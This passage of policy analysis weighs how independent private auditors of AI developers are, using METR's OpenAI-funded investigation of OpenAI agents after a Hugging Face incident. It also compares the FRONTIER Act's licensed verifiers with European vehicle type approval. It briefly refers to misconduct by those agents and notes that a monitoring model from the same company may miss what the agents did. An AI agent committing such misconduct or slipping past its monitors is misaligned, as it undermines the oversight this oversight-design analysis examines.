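METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face incident is a useful test case for the independence of private verifiers. METR published its own account of what the agents had done, which is more than most published audits of driverless cars offer. But it used about $400,000 of credits from OpenAI to run the investigation.

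Such credits pay for the use of a company's models, which investigators need because AI models do most of the reading in an investigation of this kind. If 1,000 agents each leave a log of 100,000 words, a person who reads 90,000 words a day would need about five years of working days to read them all. Credits are less tempting than a fee because nobody can pay salaries with them, but they still give the company some influence, since it decides how many to offer and whether to offer them next time. If investigators use a company's model to search for misconduct by that company's agents, the model may also overlook the same things the agents do. Checking a sample by hand or with a rival's model would reduce that risk.

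AB 1405 would probably allow such an arrangement, since it permits reasonable payment for an audit. Under the FRONTIER Act, whether it was allowed would depend on how the Under Secretary defined independence from the AI industry. A strict definition could exclude METR and similar groups, which are among the few with relevant experience. Having the government pay would be simpler. The $400,000 is less than 1% of the $45 million that the imagined team of examiners would cost.

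Access is the harder problem. METR could examine the agents only because OpenAI agreed to it. A company that expected worse findings could have refused, or handed over only selected logs. An investigator who needs the company's permission also has a reason to avoid offending it. The FRONTIER Act would replace that permission with a legal right of access, and a very large developer that withheld records could be fined up to $1 million a day. That right probably matters more to the quality of the evidence than who pays for the credits.

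### The closest match to vehicle type approval

Licensed private verification, as in the FRONTIER Act, most closely resembles vehicle type approval. In Europe, too, a private firm designated by an authority often examines the car, and the manufacturer pays the firm. Under both systems, checks also cover the company's safety management and continue once the product is in use.

The largest difference is that a European carmaker may not sell a car until the authority approves it, while under the FRONTIER Act a developer can release a model on the day it publishes its own report. If the developer releases a new model every two months, it could release three between regular IVO reports. The IVO must file an extra report within seven days of concluding that its earlier findings no longer hold, but people may already be using the model by then.

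The IVO also assesses the developer's framework and safeguards as a whole, while type approval covers a particular design. The IVO therefore need not state in its report that a specific version of a model is safe enough for a specific use. The authority would have no agreed tests to repeat, whereas vehicle authorities can rerun a braking test.

Congress could close the largest gap without creating a full licensing system for models. It could require the IVO to give an opinion on each named version before release and give the Under Secretary 30 days to object, much as the EU does for real-world tests of high-risk AI. This would delay each model by a month, but someone other than the developer would have looked at the evidence before the model reached the public.
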